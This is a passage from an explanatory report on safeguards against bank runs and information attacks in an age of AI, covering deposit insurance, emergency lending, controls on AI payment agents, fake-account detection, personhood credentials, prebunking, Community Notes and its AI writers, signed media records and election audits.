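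After the bank failures of 2023, the FDIC's *Options for Deposit Insurance Reform* (2023) compared one limit for all accounts, unlimited cover, and much higher cover for the accounts that businesses use to make payments, and preferred the last. A firm that needs $3 million for wages probably didn't choose its bank by weighing interest against risk, so insuring the money should do less to encourage risky lending. According to ABA Banking Journal, the FDIC's chairman made this argument but warned that banks and depositors might get round the definition of a payment account. The change would need an act of Congress.

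### Lending to a sound bank

A central bank can lend to a bank whose large depositors are withdrawing their money. The usual rule, from the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot, is to lend freely to solvent banks, at a high interest rate and against good collateral. In Diamond's example, if all hundred depositors demand 1.28 each, the bank needs 128 but can raise only 100 by selling its investments early. The same investments will be worth 200 if the bank holds them to the end, so the central bank can lend the 128 against them and be repaid with interest later.

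An emergency loan from the central bank is a good response to a false rumour about a sound bank. It doesn't help a bank whose assets are worth less than its debts, and officials may have only hours to decide whether a bank is sound. The loan can also cause alarm. Customers began to queue outside Northern Rock after the BBC reported that it had asked the Bank of England for emergency help.

A bank also needs collateral ready to borrow against. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank found that the bank had not tested its ability to borrow from the Fed in 2022 and lacked the arrangements to do so quickly. In January 2024 the Group of Thirty, a body of senior financiers and former officials, proposed that banks lodge enough collateral with the central bank in advance to cover all the money that could be withdrawn in a run. If the central bank will lend 70 cents per dollar of loans,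 a bank that could lose $100 billion of deposits would have to lodge about $143 billion of loans. The proposal suits runs that happen within hours, because officials would already have valued the collateral. But it would make some banks hold more safe assets and lend less.

### How authorities responded to real runs

Authorities have usually had to offer more than a loan. The table compares five responses.

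| Bank | Response | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock, 2007 | Government guaranteed deposits | Fourth day of the run | The queues ended |
| First Investment Bank, Bulgaria, 2014 | 3.3 billion leva of state support for the banking system | Within about three days | The run stopped |
| Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, 2023 | American authorities covered all deposits | Three days after the run on Silicon Valley Bank began | Both banks closed, but depositors lost nothing |
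| Credit Suisse, 2023 | Swiss central bank offered up to 50 billion francs in loans | The day after its shares plunged | Withdrawals continued, and UBS agreed to buy it three days later |
| First Republic Bank, 2023 | Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion | A week after the run on Silicon Valley Bank began | It failed six weeks later |

The size of the support seems to have mattered as much as its speed. The support in Bulgaria was about four times what First Investment Bank's customers had withdrawn in a day. First Republic lost roughly $100 billion of deposits in three months, so $30 billion in support was not enough. But First Republic and Credit Suisse had serious problems of their own, and a larger loan might only have delayed their failure.

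In March 2023, American authorities used a "systemic risk exception" to the normal limit to cover the uninsured depositors, according to RegReport's *FDIC report eyes deposit insurance reform options* (2023). The FDIC later put the cost of protecting them at about $16 billion and charged it mostly to large banks. The Fed also offered one-year loans against government-backed bonds at their face value, so a bank could borrow $100 against a bond that would sell for $85. Banks therefore didn't need to sell bonds at a loss, but the loans were generous to those that had bet badly on interest rates. Large depositors may now expect the same rescue next time, which makes them less likely to panic but also less careful about where they keep their money.

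### Stopping trades and withdrawals

American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent in a day, halt it again at 13 percent and close for the day at 20 percent. The 7 percent halt took effect four times in March 2020. A pause lets people check a false report before they sell. However, the 2013 hoax about the White House moved prices far too little to trigger a halt.

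A trading halt can make a sell-off worse if traders rush to sell before it begins. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused stock trading after a 5 percent fall and closed the market early after a 7 percent fall. Falling prices triggered both on the first day. Three days later the market was open for less than half an hour in total, and the authorities dropped the rule that week.

Limits on withdrawals have a similar weakness. The FDIC's report discusses restricting how quickly large uninsured depositors can withdraw their money, and requiring banks to set aside collateral for them. In March 2020, American money market funds, which many firms use like bank accounts, could block withdrawals once their easily sold assets fell below 30 percent of the total. Lei Li and colleagues found that investors withdrew money faster from funds close to that threshold. In 2023, regulators removed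 the funds' power to block withdrawals.

British payment firms can delay a payment by up to 72 hours if they suspect fraud, according to Mondaq's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026). That would help against criminals who use a panic to trick people into moving money to a false "safe account". It wouldn't stop frightened customers from moving their own money to another bank, because no fraud is involved.

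### Making banks stronger during a boom

The owners with $20 at stake chose safe loans, and they could absorb a $15 loss without help. Capital rules require owners to keep such a stake. Since 2010, international rules have included a countercyclical buffer, which authorities raise during a credit boom and can release in a slump. As a guide, the buffer starts when the credit-to-GDP gap passes 2 percentage points and reaches 2.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets at 10 points. A gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25 percent, or £1.25 billion for a bank with £100 billion of such assets.

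The guide misses the same risks as the gap itself. At the end of 2025 it would have implied a 1.5 percent buffer in Japan and none in the United States or the euro area, where the gaps were negative. Regulators can override it. The Bank of England raised the British buffer to 2 percent in July 2023 and treats that as the normal level, so that it has a buffer to release when an unexpected shock hits.

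The best evidence comes from Spain, which from 2000 made its banks build up reserves against future losses. Gabriel Jiménez and colleagues found that in the 2008 crisis, firms whose banks had larger reserves could borrow more and kept more of their staff. Even so, the reserves were far too small to prevent a Spanish banking crisis. Such rules address a slow credit bubble, whoever inflates it, but they don't cover lending outside the banks and do little against a sudden rumour.

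The Bank of England has recently moved towards lower capital requirements. In December 2025 it lowered its estimate of how much capital banks need, with changes due in 2027, as the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* reports. In November 2026 it announced plans to reduce requirements for lenders that mostly serve the British market. On the same day it warned that the largest builders of AI data centres were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt that year, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The two positions are consistent if British lenders hold little of that debt. But the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so it may be hard to tell where the losses would fall.

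### Rehearsing a false rumour

In a run as fast as Silicon Valley Bank's, a bank could lose more than $12 billion in deposits while it spent three hours approving a public statement. Beall and colleagues want the Financial Stability Board and the American securities regulator to test how firms handle faked videos of their executives or viral rumours about their cash. These tests could reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to publish the bank's cash position, or that staff can't tell a coordinated campaign from real customers' worries.

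British regulators oversee tests called CBEST and STAR-FS, in which hired hackers attack a financial firm's systems as a criminal might. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reports that the Bank of England is considering adding AI scenarios in which several firms are disrupted at once and have little time to respond. These tests cover computer systems, and no regulator seems to have published the results of an exercise built around a false rumour. Such an exercise could show only how the bank behaves, since the customers would be imaginary.

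### AI agents that move money

*The Mills Review*, produced for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes the £300 billion held in low-interest accounts as a failure of the savings market that AI could help correct. Customers would gain if AI agents moved that money to better accounts, but the banks that hold it now would lose some of their most stable deposits.

The Bank of England's financial policy committee has warned that widespread use of AI agents could make deposits move faster and leave less time to respond, even if every agent works as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee thinks the use of agents in the most important financial functions is still limited. In a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October 2026, 46 percent of the firms that completed it in full used agents that can act within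 set restrictions, but only 2 percent used agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered agents that firms use, so it doesn't show how many customers would let an agent move their savings.

By late November 2026 British regulators had explained how they expected firms to handle AI agents, but most new rules were still plans. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out its expectations for financial firms, technology companies and social media platforms. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), some products may need authorisation at launch and others later, as they develop. The FCA is most concerned about agents that start transactions, borrow or invest at speed. PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that in October the FCA announced plans for a framework covering an agent's identity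 and the authority its user has given it. The Treasury's consultation on consent and liability for payments made by agents closed on 6 October.

Some banks have meanwhile restricted outside software's access to customers' accounts. This is the most direct control, though it also protects banks from competition.

One way to control AI agents is to make the customer approve each payment. In September 2026 the payments company GoCardless and the food bank charity Trussell tested this with real donors. GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes how an agent arranges a donation in a chat and the donor then confirms the payment. But Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, doubts that people can approve everything agents do, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules*.

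Authorisation should help against rogue or hijacked agents, and would make it clearer who pays for a mistake. It doesn't stop thousands of properly authorised agents from withdrawing deposits at the same time, which a speed limit would address more directly. Suppose agents control 40 percent of a bank's deposits, and the bank has cash and easily sold assets worth 20 percent. If the agents all withdraw at once, the bank runs out halfway through. If each agent can move only a tenth of its customer's balance a day without the customer's approval, they withdraw 4 percent of deposits a day at first, and the bank has at least five days to respond. This hypothetical rule could fail as the money market restrictions did, with agents starting to withdraw earlier because withdrawing takes longer.

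### Ranking accounts by their friends

Reputation systems have no insurer, so their main protection is to limit what false identities can do. A system can start from a few people who are already trusted, as EigenTrust does. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues used this idea in SybilRank, a method described in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012).

Suppose a social network has four real users, all friends with one another, and three fakes, also all friends with one another. One real user has also accepted a friend request from a fake. The operator gives 100 units of trust to a different real user, whom it has checked. In each round, every user divides all her trust equally among her friends. After three rounds, the operator stops and divides each user's trust by her number of friends, so that popularity alone doesn't raise a score. The table shows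 the results for this network and for one in which each fake has befriended a different real user.

| User | One fake has a real friend | Every fake has a real friend |
|---|---|---|
| The user the operator checked | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| The other real users | 6.5 to 7.4 | 4.9 |
| The fakes | 1.4 to 1.9 | 3.2 |

In the first network, trust can reach the fakes through only one friendship, so little of it arrives before the operator stops the rounds. If the rounds continued forever, everyone would score 5. In the second network, the fakes still rank last, but the gap is much smaller.

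Cao and colleagues tried SybilRank on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users. About 90 percent of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, compared with about 5 percent of the accounts that users had reported. The method gives human inspectors a list to check and leaves the decision to them, which is sensible because real users resent being wrongly suspended.

SybilRank was designed to detect fake accounts made cheaply and in bulk, which few real people were expected to befriend. Boshmaf (2016) tested a successor called Íntegro, which predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes and lets less trust flow through them. On the social network Tuenti, it was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes a method that caught new fakes on Facebook after only a few friend requests, partly by using the recipients' responses. None of these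 trials involved AI personas that had spent a year making friends with real people.

### Slower trust and second opinions

An entry fee can be easier for attackers to pay than for some honest users. At $8 a month each, a thousand accounts cost $8,000 a month, which a government or a successful fraudster can easily pay, while a student in a poor country may not be able to afford even one account.

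A reputation system can also require members to keep earning trust. Suppose a marketplace halves the weight of a sale every six months. A thousand good sales from two years ago then count as about 63, so a fraudster gains little by buying an old account. An honest seller who returns after a long illness loses reputation in the same way. The marketplace could also stop a reputation from carrying over to bigger transactions, so that 500 sales of $10 books don't qualify someone to take payment in advance for $2,000 cameras.

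Neither rule would have stopped Jia Tan, who kept doing good work on XZ Utils until the end. Requiring a second person to approve each change might have. Suppose an attacker secretly controls two of a project's ten reviewers. If the project picks one reviewer at random, it picks one of the attacker's 20 percent of the time. If it picks two and both must approve, it picks both of the attacker's only about 2 percent of the time. The choice has to be random, because an attacker who can choose the reviewers will choose the two he controls. The project also needs enough reviewers, and XZ Utils had only one exhausted volunteer.

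### Proving that an account belongs to a person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to limit false identities without making people reveal their names. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person who has not already received a credential from it. The check has to involve something offline, such as an office visit or a passport, because an AI can't appear in person. The person can then prove to a website that she holds a valid credential and, if the website needs to know, that she hasn't used it there before.

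One way to do this is to keep a secret number on her phone. The phone combines it with the website's name to produce a code, and a mathematical proof shows that the code came from a valid credential without revealing which one. A website gets the same code from her every time, so it can refuse her a second account or keep her out if it has banned her, but other websites get unrelated codes. The issuer can't find out where she has used the credential, even by comparing records with the websites.

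Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, so that no single one can shut a person out of the internet. This slightly weakens the limit on accounts per person. If a neighbourhood forum accepts five issuers, one person can open five accounts, so an attacker who wants 20 invented residents needs at least four people.

An attacker can also rent credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify an account and then hand it to an AI. If a thousand people would each do this for $50, a thousand personas would cost $50,000, which is little to a state. Credentials that expire quickly would force the attacker to keep paying. And when a website bans one of his accounts, he must find another person, which is harder than finding another email address.

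A corrupt issuer is a worse problem. Suppose a government has 10 million adult citizens, gives credentials to 6 million of them and secretly creates 500,000 more for its propagandists. The total of 6.5 million is still plausible, and no website can identify the extra credentials, because the system hides which credential anyone is using. Outside auditors might find them. Websites might also stop accepting that issuer's credentials, but this would shut out 6 million real people. The government could also refuse credentials to its critics.

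The credentials don't prove that someone is honest, since a real person can post lies or let an AI write them. Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company behind World ID, a similar existing scheme. They disclose this and don't endorse any particular system.

### How well tested they are

The table compares the evidence for the main safeguards.

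| Safeguard | Works best against | Misses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit insurance | Rumours that reach ordinary savers | Large uninsured deposits | Many crises |
| Emergency lending | Runs on sound banks | Insolvent banks | Many crises, with mixed results |
| Trading halts | Sudden panic in shares | Withdrawals from banks | Several crises, with mixed results |
| Capital that rises in a boom | Credit bubbles | Lending outside banks | A few crises |
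| SybilRank and its successors | Cheap fakes in bulk | Patient fakes with real friends | Trials on real social networks |
| Personhood credentials | One person with many accounts | Rented identities, corrupt issuers | Mostly proposals |
| Rumour exercises | Slow or confused responses | Whether customers would believe the bank | Proposals |
| Controls on payment agents | Rogue or hijacked agents | Authorised agents that all leave together | Proposals and small trials |

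Even the safeguards with the longest records have mostly been tested in unplanned panics. An attacker who knows that insured savers tend to leave their money in the bank will aim a rumour at company treasurers instead, and can wait until Monday morning, when officials don't have a weekend to arrange a rescue.

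## Safeguards for public information and institutions

Deposit insurance protects savers even if they can't tell whether a rumour about their bank is true. Voters have no equivalent protection, so to tell whether an election was fair, they need help judging what they read or a way to check the election itself.

### Warning people in advance

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or a manipulation technique before they meet it. A short text, video or game usually presents a weakened example and explains what is wrong with it. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people on how long the protection lasts.

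In one experiment, people read a petition that wrongly suggested scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the climate. Their average estimate of how many scientists agree fell from 84 to 80 percent. Among people who read a refutation of it before seeing the petition, the average rose from 85 to 92 percent.

The table gives the effects of three formats in standard deviations. An effect of 0.3 puts the average person who received the warning ahead of about 62 percent of those who didn't.

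| Format | At once | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game about six techniques | 0.78 | 0.24, possibly chance | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.44 |

The most effective video reminder explained the technique again, while one that only stressed the danger of misinformation added little. The video results were inconsistent, however, and Maertens and colleagues report that the effect faded within two weeks without a reminder. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, puts the duration at a week or more, and up to three months or more with reminders. A campaign to protect an election would therefore have to repeat its warnings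 shortly before the vote.

The largest prebunking campaign so far reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the European elections of June 2024. Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues later tested its videos on almost 20,000 people aged 45 and over (*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, 2026). Viewers became better at recognising tricks such as scapegoating, but the effect sizes ranged only from about 0.08 to 0.38. The researchers measured them immediately after the video. Google's own surveys of YouTube viewers found an average improvement of 1.53 percent. Google helped make the videos, and its staff co-wrote both studies. Participants in both studies judged sample material, so it is unclear whether they would resist a rumour from a friend.

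Warnings can also make people doubt true news. Suppose someone reads 1,000 news items, of which 50 are false, and believes 60 percent of the false ones and 90 percent of the true ones. If a vague warning lowers both figures by 10 percentage points, she believes five fewer false items and 95 fewer true ones.

In experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, published in 2024, Emma Hoes and colleagues found that fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones. But when Almog Simchon and colleagues pooled 33 prebunking experiments in 2025, they found that people got better at telling reliable from unreliable news without becoming more suspicious in general. Specific warnings therefore seem safer than telling people to be on their guard.

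An explanation of how officials secure elections may not need to include a warning about false claims. John Carey and colleagues reported in 2025 that such explanations raised confidence in elections in the United States and Brazil. In a further American test, the explanation worked at least as well without the warning.

### Notes that both sides accept

Community Notes, on the social network X, lets volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's corrections. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In the version that X published in 2022, a formula explains each rating as

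rating = *m* + *u* + *n* + *v* × *s*

Here *m* is the average rating, *u* is how generous the rater is, *v* is the rater's viewpoint and *s* is the note's slant. The remaining term, *n*, is the note's appeal to people of any viewpoint, and X displays the note if *n* is at least about 0.4. X estimates all these numbers from past ratings, so nobody has to state a political view.

Suppose "helpful" counts as 1 and "unhelpful" as 0, the average rating is 0.5, raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. Ninety raters from one side like a note and ten from the other side dislike it. A slant of 0.5 explains every rating, so *n* is zero and the note stays hidden despite 90 percent support. If 46 out of 50 raters on each side like another note, slant explains nothing, *n* is 0.42 and X displays it. (The real formula also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.)

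Community notes considerably reduce reposting once they are displayed, but they usually appear late. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed 40,078 posts from 2023 and compared those that received a note with similar posts that didn't. After a note appeared, people reposted the post 46 percent less than they otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only 11.6 percent. These figures imply that about three quarters of the reposts had already happened before the note appeared. If the note had appeared when only half of them had happened, it would have cut the total by about 23 percent.

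*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) found that X displayed 8.3 percent of the Community Notes that volunteers wrote in the first four years, after an average delay of 26 hours. Nearly 88 percent remained in a queue for more ratings. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no measurable fall in misleading posts by users after they were corrected.

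The agreement rule prevents one party from using notes to attack the other, but it also makes the system weakest on the claims that matter most for collective trust. If one side firmly believes that officials stole an election, its raters may reject an accurate correction. In August 2023, Donald Trump posted his mug shot with the words "Election Interference". Volunteers wrote 90 notes on the post, but X had displayed none of them when Mohammadi and colleagues wrote their paper.

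An attacker could also join the raters. Mohammadi and colleagues cite simulations by Truong and colleagues in which a small share of biased or careless raters kept helpful notes from appearing. To join, volunteers need a verified phone number and six months on X, and a patient state could arrange both for thousands of accounts. Personhood credentials would make this more expensive.

### When AI writes the notes

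Since September 2025, outside developers and X's own staff have been able to run AI programs that write notes, though human raters still decide which notes appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) built the largest of these programs for X and describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. In June 2026 it wrote 52 percent of the notes X displayed. The daily number of displayed notes, from humans and AI together, rose by 86 percent in about a year.

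Outside studies disagree about whether X displays a larger share of AI notes than of human notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X displayed 18 percent of AI notes and 8.9 percent of human notes between September 2025 and March 2026. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), a field test of a single AI writer, found the reverse, with 13 percent of AI notes displayed and 18 percent of human ones, though raters judged fewer of the AI notes unhelpful. The AI writer tended to submit its notes later, so they collected fewer ratings, which may explain part of the difference in display rates. The R Street figures are not a fair comparison, because AI writers and humans don't attempt the same mix of posts.

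Writing notes faster can remove only part of the delay. *Better with Experience* (2026), a study of notes on health claims, found that volunteers typically took six to seven hours to write a note and raters took another six to seven to reach a verdict. An AI that wrote instantly would roughly halve the wait. R Street found that AI and human notes both took about six hours after submission to get a verdict.

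The AI writer also deletes its own notes if early ratings suggest they will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but a few hostile early raters might be able to get an accurate note removed.

Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* argues that a system meant to give the public a voice now depends on a tiny group of operators. Some concentration existed before. In 2024, 1 percent of authors wrote almost a third of the helpful notes, according to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*. But if X's own program overlooks a subject and nobody else writes a note, raters have nothing to approve, so human authors remain useful. In June 2026, AI had proposed no note for 30 percent of the posts that displayed one.

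### Signed records of where media came from

Prebunking and notes mostly deal with false claims. Signed records could also help people prove that a recording is genuine, which would weaken the liar's dividend.

Some cameras calculate a digital fingerprint of each photograph, a short code that would change if anyone altered the picture. They then sign the fingerprint with a secret key stored in the camera. If an editor crops the picture, the editing software adds a signed entry describing the change. A reader's software can check the signatures and display the history. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations founded a coalition in 2021 to develop a common standard, called C2PA.

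The record often doesn't reach the reader. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. A screenshot also doesn't include the record.

A picture with a valid signature can still mislead. A camera can sign a photograph of a screen that displays a fake, and a real picture can carry a false caption. The signing can also fail. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its service and cancelled its certificates after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras sign a picture that the camera hadn't taken.

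In 2023, Kevin Feng and colleagues tested how signed records affected 595 social media users' trust in media. The records helped people recognise deceptive media, but an incomplete or invalid record also made them doubt honest media. This could hurt a witness who films a police beating on an old phone, or who removes the record to protect her identity. If viewers come to expect signatures, officials could dismiss her video for lacking one. Signed records are therefore most useful to news organisations and public bodies, which can sign everything they publish.

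### Disrupting a campaign stage by stage

An influence operation has to complete several steps before it reaches the public, and defenders can interfere with each one. In *Influence Operations Kill Chain*, published on his blog Schneier on Security in 2019, Schneier identifies eight steps and suggests countermeasures. "Kill chain" was originally a military term for the stages of an attack. Cybersecurity specialists adopted it because defenders can try to stop an attack at any stage.

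| What the attacker does | What defenders can do |
|---|---|
| Finds divisions in a society | Strengthen shared institutions, and make it costly for politicians to exploit the divisions |
| Builds an audience | Delete false accounts before they gain followers |
| Spreads conflicting stories | Label fakes and teach people to recognise them |
| Mixes in some truth, such as stolen emails | Report the wider story as well as the leak |
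| Hides its role | Identify the attacker quickly |
| Wins over sincere supporters | Answer through other influential people |
| Denies involvement | Publish convincing evidence |
| Continues for years | Disrupt its computers, impose sanctions and charge its staff |

Several weak defences can together stop most campaigns. If each countermeasure stopped a fifth of the campaigns that reached it, and every campaign had to pass all eight, about 17 percent would get through. But Schneier notes that attackers can skip steps or change their order. A campaign that needed only four steps would get through about 41 percent of the time. The countermeasures might also fail together, for example if a social media company stopped cooperating.

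Schneier worried that debunking a story amplifies it. Later research has mostly found that corrections reduce belief in a false claim, so his worry is a weaker reason to stay silent than it seemed in 2019. His demand for public evidence has held up better, since officials who ask people to trust a secret finding rely on the trust that is under attack. A reader of the blog raised the harder problem that propagandists would want to capture a central body that decides what counts as disinformation.

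Most of these countermeasures are also better suited for use against foreign attackers than domestic ones. A government can sanction a foreign company that runs fake accounts, but it should not sanction a citizen for doubting an election. Yet Farrell and Schneier consider domestic attackers just as dangerous. In *Information Attacks against Democracies*, they propose strengthening public confidence in the systems a democracy relies on, and making political funding transparent to make it harder for foreign groups to work with domestic ones.

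The EU has since adopted a version of the funding proposal. Since October 2025, political advertisements have had to state who paid for them, and sponsors from outside the EU may not buy any in the three months before an election. Google and Meta responded by refusing all political advertising in the EU. Their refusal closed one route for hidden money, but it also deprived small parties of a cheap way to reach voters.

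### Results that people can check

Paper ballots protect an election against both insiders and foreigners, because officials can check the machine count against the paper. This safeguard doesn't require officials to decide whose speech is dangerous. In a risk-limiting audit, they check the result against a random sample of the paper ballots, and keep adding ballots until the sample strongly supports the result or they have counted every ballot.

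One method of auditing an election, which Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates published in 2012, needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose the machines report that Ms Reed beat Mr Cole by 55 percent to 45. Officials start with the number 1 and draw ballots at random. They multiply the number by 1.1 for each vote for Reed (0.55 divided by 0.5) and by 0.9 for each vote for Cole (0.45 divided by 0.5). They stop when it reaches 20. If Reed had really lost or tied, the chance of ever reaching 20 would be at most one in 20.

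If 330 of the first 600 ballots are for Reed, the number is about 20.2 and the audit ends. About 600 ballots would typically be enough whether the election is in a town or a large country. A closer race needs far more, around 15,000 if Reed's reported share is 51 percent.

An audit of paper ballots can't detect ballots that someone added or removed before the count, so officials also have to account for every ballot and keep the ballots secure. Even a sound audit doesn't convince everyone. Most Republicans still doubted Biden's victory after Georgia's hand recount in 2020. But the paper ballots gave judges and election officials evidence to rely on when they refused to change the result.

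Official statistics need similar protection. Argentina's government took control of inflation figures in 2007 and later fined economists who published higher estimates. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites and found inflation nearly three times the official rate. The public was right to distrust the official figure, and people could use his independent estimate to see how inaccurate it was.

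A government can also attack accurate figures. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report and claimed, without evidence, that the numbers were rigged. In *Defending Democratic Mechanisms and Institutions against Information Attacks*, Farrell and Schneier had suggested requiring both parties to agree on the director of the census and making it hard for politicians to pressure the director afterwards. Publishing methods and anonymised data would let outsiders check the agencies' work. Damage to these agencies would also weaken other safeguards that rely on their data. R Street found that notes disputing factual claims on X cited American statistical agencies more than 3,500 times.

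Courts can make people produce evidence for what they say. Fox News broadcast false claims that the voting machine company Dominion had rigged the 2020 election. Dominion's lawsuit uncovered messages in which Fox hosts and executives privately dismissed the claims, and in April 2023 Fox paid $787.5 million to settle. The settlement came more than two years after the election, too late to prevent the harm, though it may make other broadcasters more careful. This remedy depends on judges whom the government can't dismiss for an unwelcome ruling. Otherwise, the public can't tell whether a verdict in the government's favour reflects the evidence or the judge's fear of dismissal.

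### Public bodies and laws in late 2026

Sweden set up its Psychological Defence Agency in January 2022 to identify and counter foreign influence operations. It soon had to respond to false claims on social media that Swedish social workers were kidnapping Muslim children. The agency may act only against foreign campaigns, which protects Swedes' right to criticise their government. But foreign campaigns are not always easy to separate from domestic criticism. Some parents had genuine complaints about losing custody of their children, and foreign accounts repeated those complaints alongside the false claims.

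The European Democracy Shield, which the European Commission presented in November 2025, is mainly a plan for cooperation and funding. It includes a centre where EU countries can share warnings, a network of fact-checkers and support for independent media. Countries choose whether to join the centre, so the plan's effect will depend heavily on which ones do.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban could cover a chatbot designed to trick people out of their savings. However, a foreign intelligence service would ignore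 it, and it would be hard to apply to a thousand fake accounts that pose as residents and each post something harmless.

The United States, by contrast, cut back its federal work against foreign influence in 2025. In February the Attorney General disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the federal cybersecurity agency suspended staff who had worked on election disinformation. The State Department closed its office against foreign information manipulation in April. In August the Director of National Intelligence announced deep cuts to the centre that coordinated intelligence on foreign influence. Schneier had cited cooperation between such agencies and social media companies as a success in the 2018 elections. Nobody has measured the effects of these cuts, and doing so will be difficult because the affected units collected and published much of the evidence.

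### Limits on the protectors

American officials said they were closing these units because the units had censored citizens. The State Department's earlier centre against foreign propaganda had given $100,000 to the Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation that also rated several conservative American news outlets as high risk. The grant was for work on foreign disinformation, but conservatives had reason to object to public money going to a body that discouraged advertisers from using their outlets. In a related case in 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that people suing over officials' pressure on social media companies to remove posts had no standing. It did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

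Singapore's law against online falsehoods, in force since 2019, lets a minister order someone to publish a correction. The person can challenge the order in court only after asking the minister to withdraw it. Within weeks of the law taking effect, ministers used it against opposition politicians. Even if every order had been accurate, one side in a political argument was deciding which of its opponents' statements needed correcting.

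Defenders of public agencies reply that closing them leaves the work to companies and foreign governments, which voters can't remove. The objection also applies more to ordering a newspaper to delete an article, which restricts speech, than to publishing evidence about a foreign network, which doesn't. France's agency against foreign digital interference, VIGINUM, works from publicly available material and publishes technical reports that outsiders can examine. A committee that includes a senior judge, researchers and a journalist reviews its work. Restricting the agency to foreign campaigns, as Sweden does, and using outside reviewers, as France does, reduce the danger of abuse, but a determined government could change the law or replace the committee.

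A safeguard that raises trust can also do harm if the institution doesn't deserve that trust. Suppose a ministry publishes false hospital waiting times and runs a campaign that raises public trust in them from 40 to 60 percent. A survey would show an improvement, but more patients would make bad decisions about where to seek treatment. If the ministry instead let auditors check the figures, trust might fall at first, and the ministry would have to correct the figures to regain it.
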